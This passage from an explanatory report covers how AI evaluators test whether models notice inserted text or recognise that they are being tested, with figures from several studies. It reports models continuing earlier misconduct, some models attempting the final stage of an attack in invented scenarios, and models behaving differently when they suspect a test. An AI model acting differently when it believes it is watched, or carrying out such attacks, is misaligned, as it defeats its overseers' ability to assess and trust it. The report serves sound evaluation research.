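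GPT-5.2 avoided further misconduct about 94% of the time, and the much older Claude 3 Haiku about 58%. Models much less often admitted that the earlier actions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 did so most often, about 48% of the time, and most models did so less than 10% of the time.

These results could mean that newer models are better behaved. But a model might also stop because it can tell that it didn't write the earlier text or that it is in a test. In either case, it might behave worse in a real situation. The researchers therefore asked each model afterwards whether it had written the earlier messages. Claude Opus 4.5 answered no for 88% of the transcripts.

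This 88% is hard to interpret because there was no control. The researchers had no transcripts of similar misconduct that Opus 4.5 had written, so they couldn't measure how often it would disown its own text. A well-behaved model might deny writing any transcript of serious misconduct because the behavior seems out of character.

### Telling inserted text from the model's own

To avoid this problem, Wang and colleagues also measured prefill awareness, a model's ability to tell inserted text from its own, on their harmless preference questions, such as whether it prefers indie or blockbuster games. They inserted text arguing against the model's usual choice as the start of its reasoning, the start of its answer, or a complete earlier reply.

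The researchers measured two outcomes. A model resisted the insertion if its final answer moved away from the inserted opinion. It detected the insertion if, when asked afterwards, it said that some of its earlier text was not its own. To count false alarms, the researchers asked the same question about replies the model had written itself.

Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the opposing insertions, depending on their position, and had no false alarms. But it often detected an insertion and still followed it, or resisted one without detecting it.

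| Inserted text | Detected | Detected but followed | Resisted but not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier reply | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Across eight models, detection and resistance were almost unrelated (correlation 0.08). When another model rewrote the inserted text in its own style, Claude models detected it much more often but were hardly more likely to resist it. Resistance depended mainly on whether the insertion disagreed with the model's usual preference. A model can therefore return to its usual answer without any sign that it has noticed the insertion.

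The difference was greater on questions about ethics and the model's own conduct. Opus 4.5 resisted inserted opposing reasoning 86.8% of the time on these questions, compared with about half the time on the everyday ones. Its ability to detect the inserted text fell almost to chance, and it usually treated the text as its own mistake or objected that the question was misleading.

How testers ask about insertions also affects the results. Letting Opus 4.5 reason before answering raised its detection of inserted reasoning to as much as 95%. Warning it about insertions at the start raised both detection and resistance, but it also made the model move away more often from opinions in replies it really had written (12% of the time, up from 1%). The prompt in *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) is more specific. It tells Llama 3.1 70B Instruct that there is a 50% chance that researchers wrote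 the start of its reply, and lists signs to look for. Such prompts show what a model can detect when told to look. In another set of conversations, models simply asked to continue almost never mentioned that a reply wasn't theirs, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

Some of the clues came from the test itself. The researchers couldn't write the Claude models' private reasoning, so they inserted it as visible text between "thinking" tags. When Opus 4.5 explained how it had detected these insertions, it mentioned unusual structure in 97% of cases, mostly because of the tags. A more natural insertion might have been harder to detect.

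The researchers initially missed another clue. They stored their transcripts in Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute. When Inspect reloaded messages by GPT-5.2, it sometimes added a hidden tag containing a coded message number. The tag didn't appear in Inspect's transcript viewer, but it was in the text sent to Opus 4.5, which cited it as evidence that the messages weren't its own. On chat transcripts, Opus 4.5's attribution rate was 34% with the tags and 10% without them. On coding tasks, the rate was 43% with the tags and 51% without them, but with only 47 transcripts in each condition, that difference could easily be chance.

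### Knowing that it is a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a separate problem from a model noticing that its replies were edited. A model might recognise that a scenario is invented even if it wrote every reply itself, and it might notice an edited reply but still treat the conversation as real.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between unprompted and prompted evaluation awareness. Unprompted awareness is how often a model mentions being tested without being asked. In tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested in 17.1% of cases when it could reason first, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. Prompted awareness is how well a model can identify a test when asked. The researchers measured this by showing the model a real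 transcript and a test transcript and asking which was the test, or by asking at the end of one transcript whether it had been a test.

A model may recognise a test from the task or from the environment, such as unrealistic results from tools. To separate the two, Souly and colleagues used their simulated environment to rerun tasks that their own staff had done with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The best model could tell the real transcripts from the simulated ones only 62% of the time, so the environment was fairly realistic. But models still identified the sabotage scenarios as tests more easily than real work, presumably because of what the tasks asked them to do.

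Replaying real conversations avoids most of these clues. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as real use or tests. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests, which it often identified by their format, such as exam-style questions.

A model's suspicions can distort results in either direction. It may do things it wouldn't do in reality if it thinks the people and computers in a scenario aren't real, and it may behave better than usual if it thinks someone is testing its alignment. Both problems affected a second experiment by Järviniemi and colleagues, which tested eight models on 100 invented scenarios similar to the July incident. Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack in 60% of runs, and the later Claude Opus 5.5 never did. But Opus 5.5 was also much more likely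 to consider that it was in an alignment test, so the researchers couldn't tell whether its alignment had improved. GPT-6 Astra attempted an attack in 32% of runs, but in 89% it reasoned that its tool results were fake.

### Checking a restarted test

A tester should first restart the model from one of its own unedited transcripts and check that it behaves as it did originally. If an agent made a mistake in 20% of real runs but makes it in only 2% of restarts, something is wrong with the restart, and comparisons between edited versions may be wrong too. OpenAI used this check to trace its worst forecasting errors to the simulation.

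An insertion should match the model's own style and format. The simplest way to achieve this is to have the model write it, either by sampling until it produces the required idea or by giving it examples of its own replies to imitate. When Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 five such examples, its detection of inserted reasoning fell from 34% to 6%, and its detection of the other two kinds of insertion fell to zero. Its resistance to the insertions fell less, so even a well-disguised insertion may not have the intended effect. The tester should also read the exact request the software sends to the model, because a transcript viewer can hide stray tags.

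A test that asks a model whether it wrote a transcript needs controls that the model did write, preferably on the same tasks. Suppose a model answers "not me" for 88% of inserted transcripts. If it gives the same answer for 80% of its own, its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two kinds, is only (88 + 20) / 2 = 54%, where guessing would give 50%. If it never denies writing its own transcripts, its balanced accuracy is 94%. On coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful work as well as other models' work. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to claim work that had succeeded, whoever had done it, so the controls should include similar numbers of successes and failures.

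The tester should measure prefill awareness and evaluation awareness separately from each other and from the behaviour. After each continuation, they can make two copies of the transcript, then ask the model in one copy whether it wrote the earlier messages and in the other whether the situation was a test. Using separate copies keeps each question from influencing the answer to the other, and asking after the continuation keeps both questions from influencing the behaviour.

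If an automated auditor can go back and try again, the tester also has to decide which attempts to count. Suppose a model mentions being tested in the first two attempts at a scenario but not in the third. The rate is 0% if the tester counts only the last attempt, 67% if they average all three, and 100% if they check whether the model mentioned the test in any attempt. Souly and colleagues report all three measures, because the last attempt alone would hide that the auditor had kept trying until the model stopped mentioning the test.
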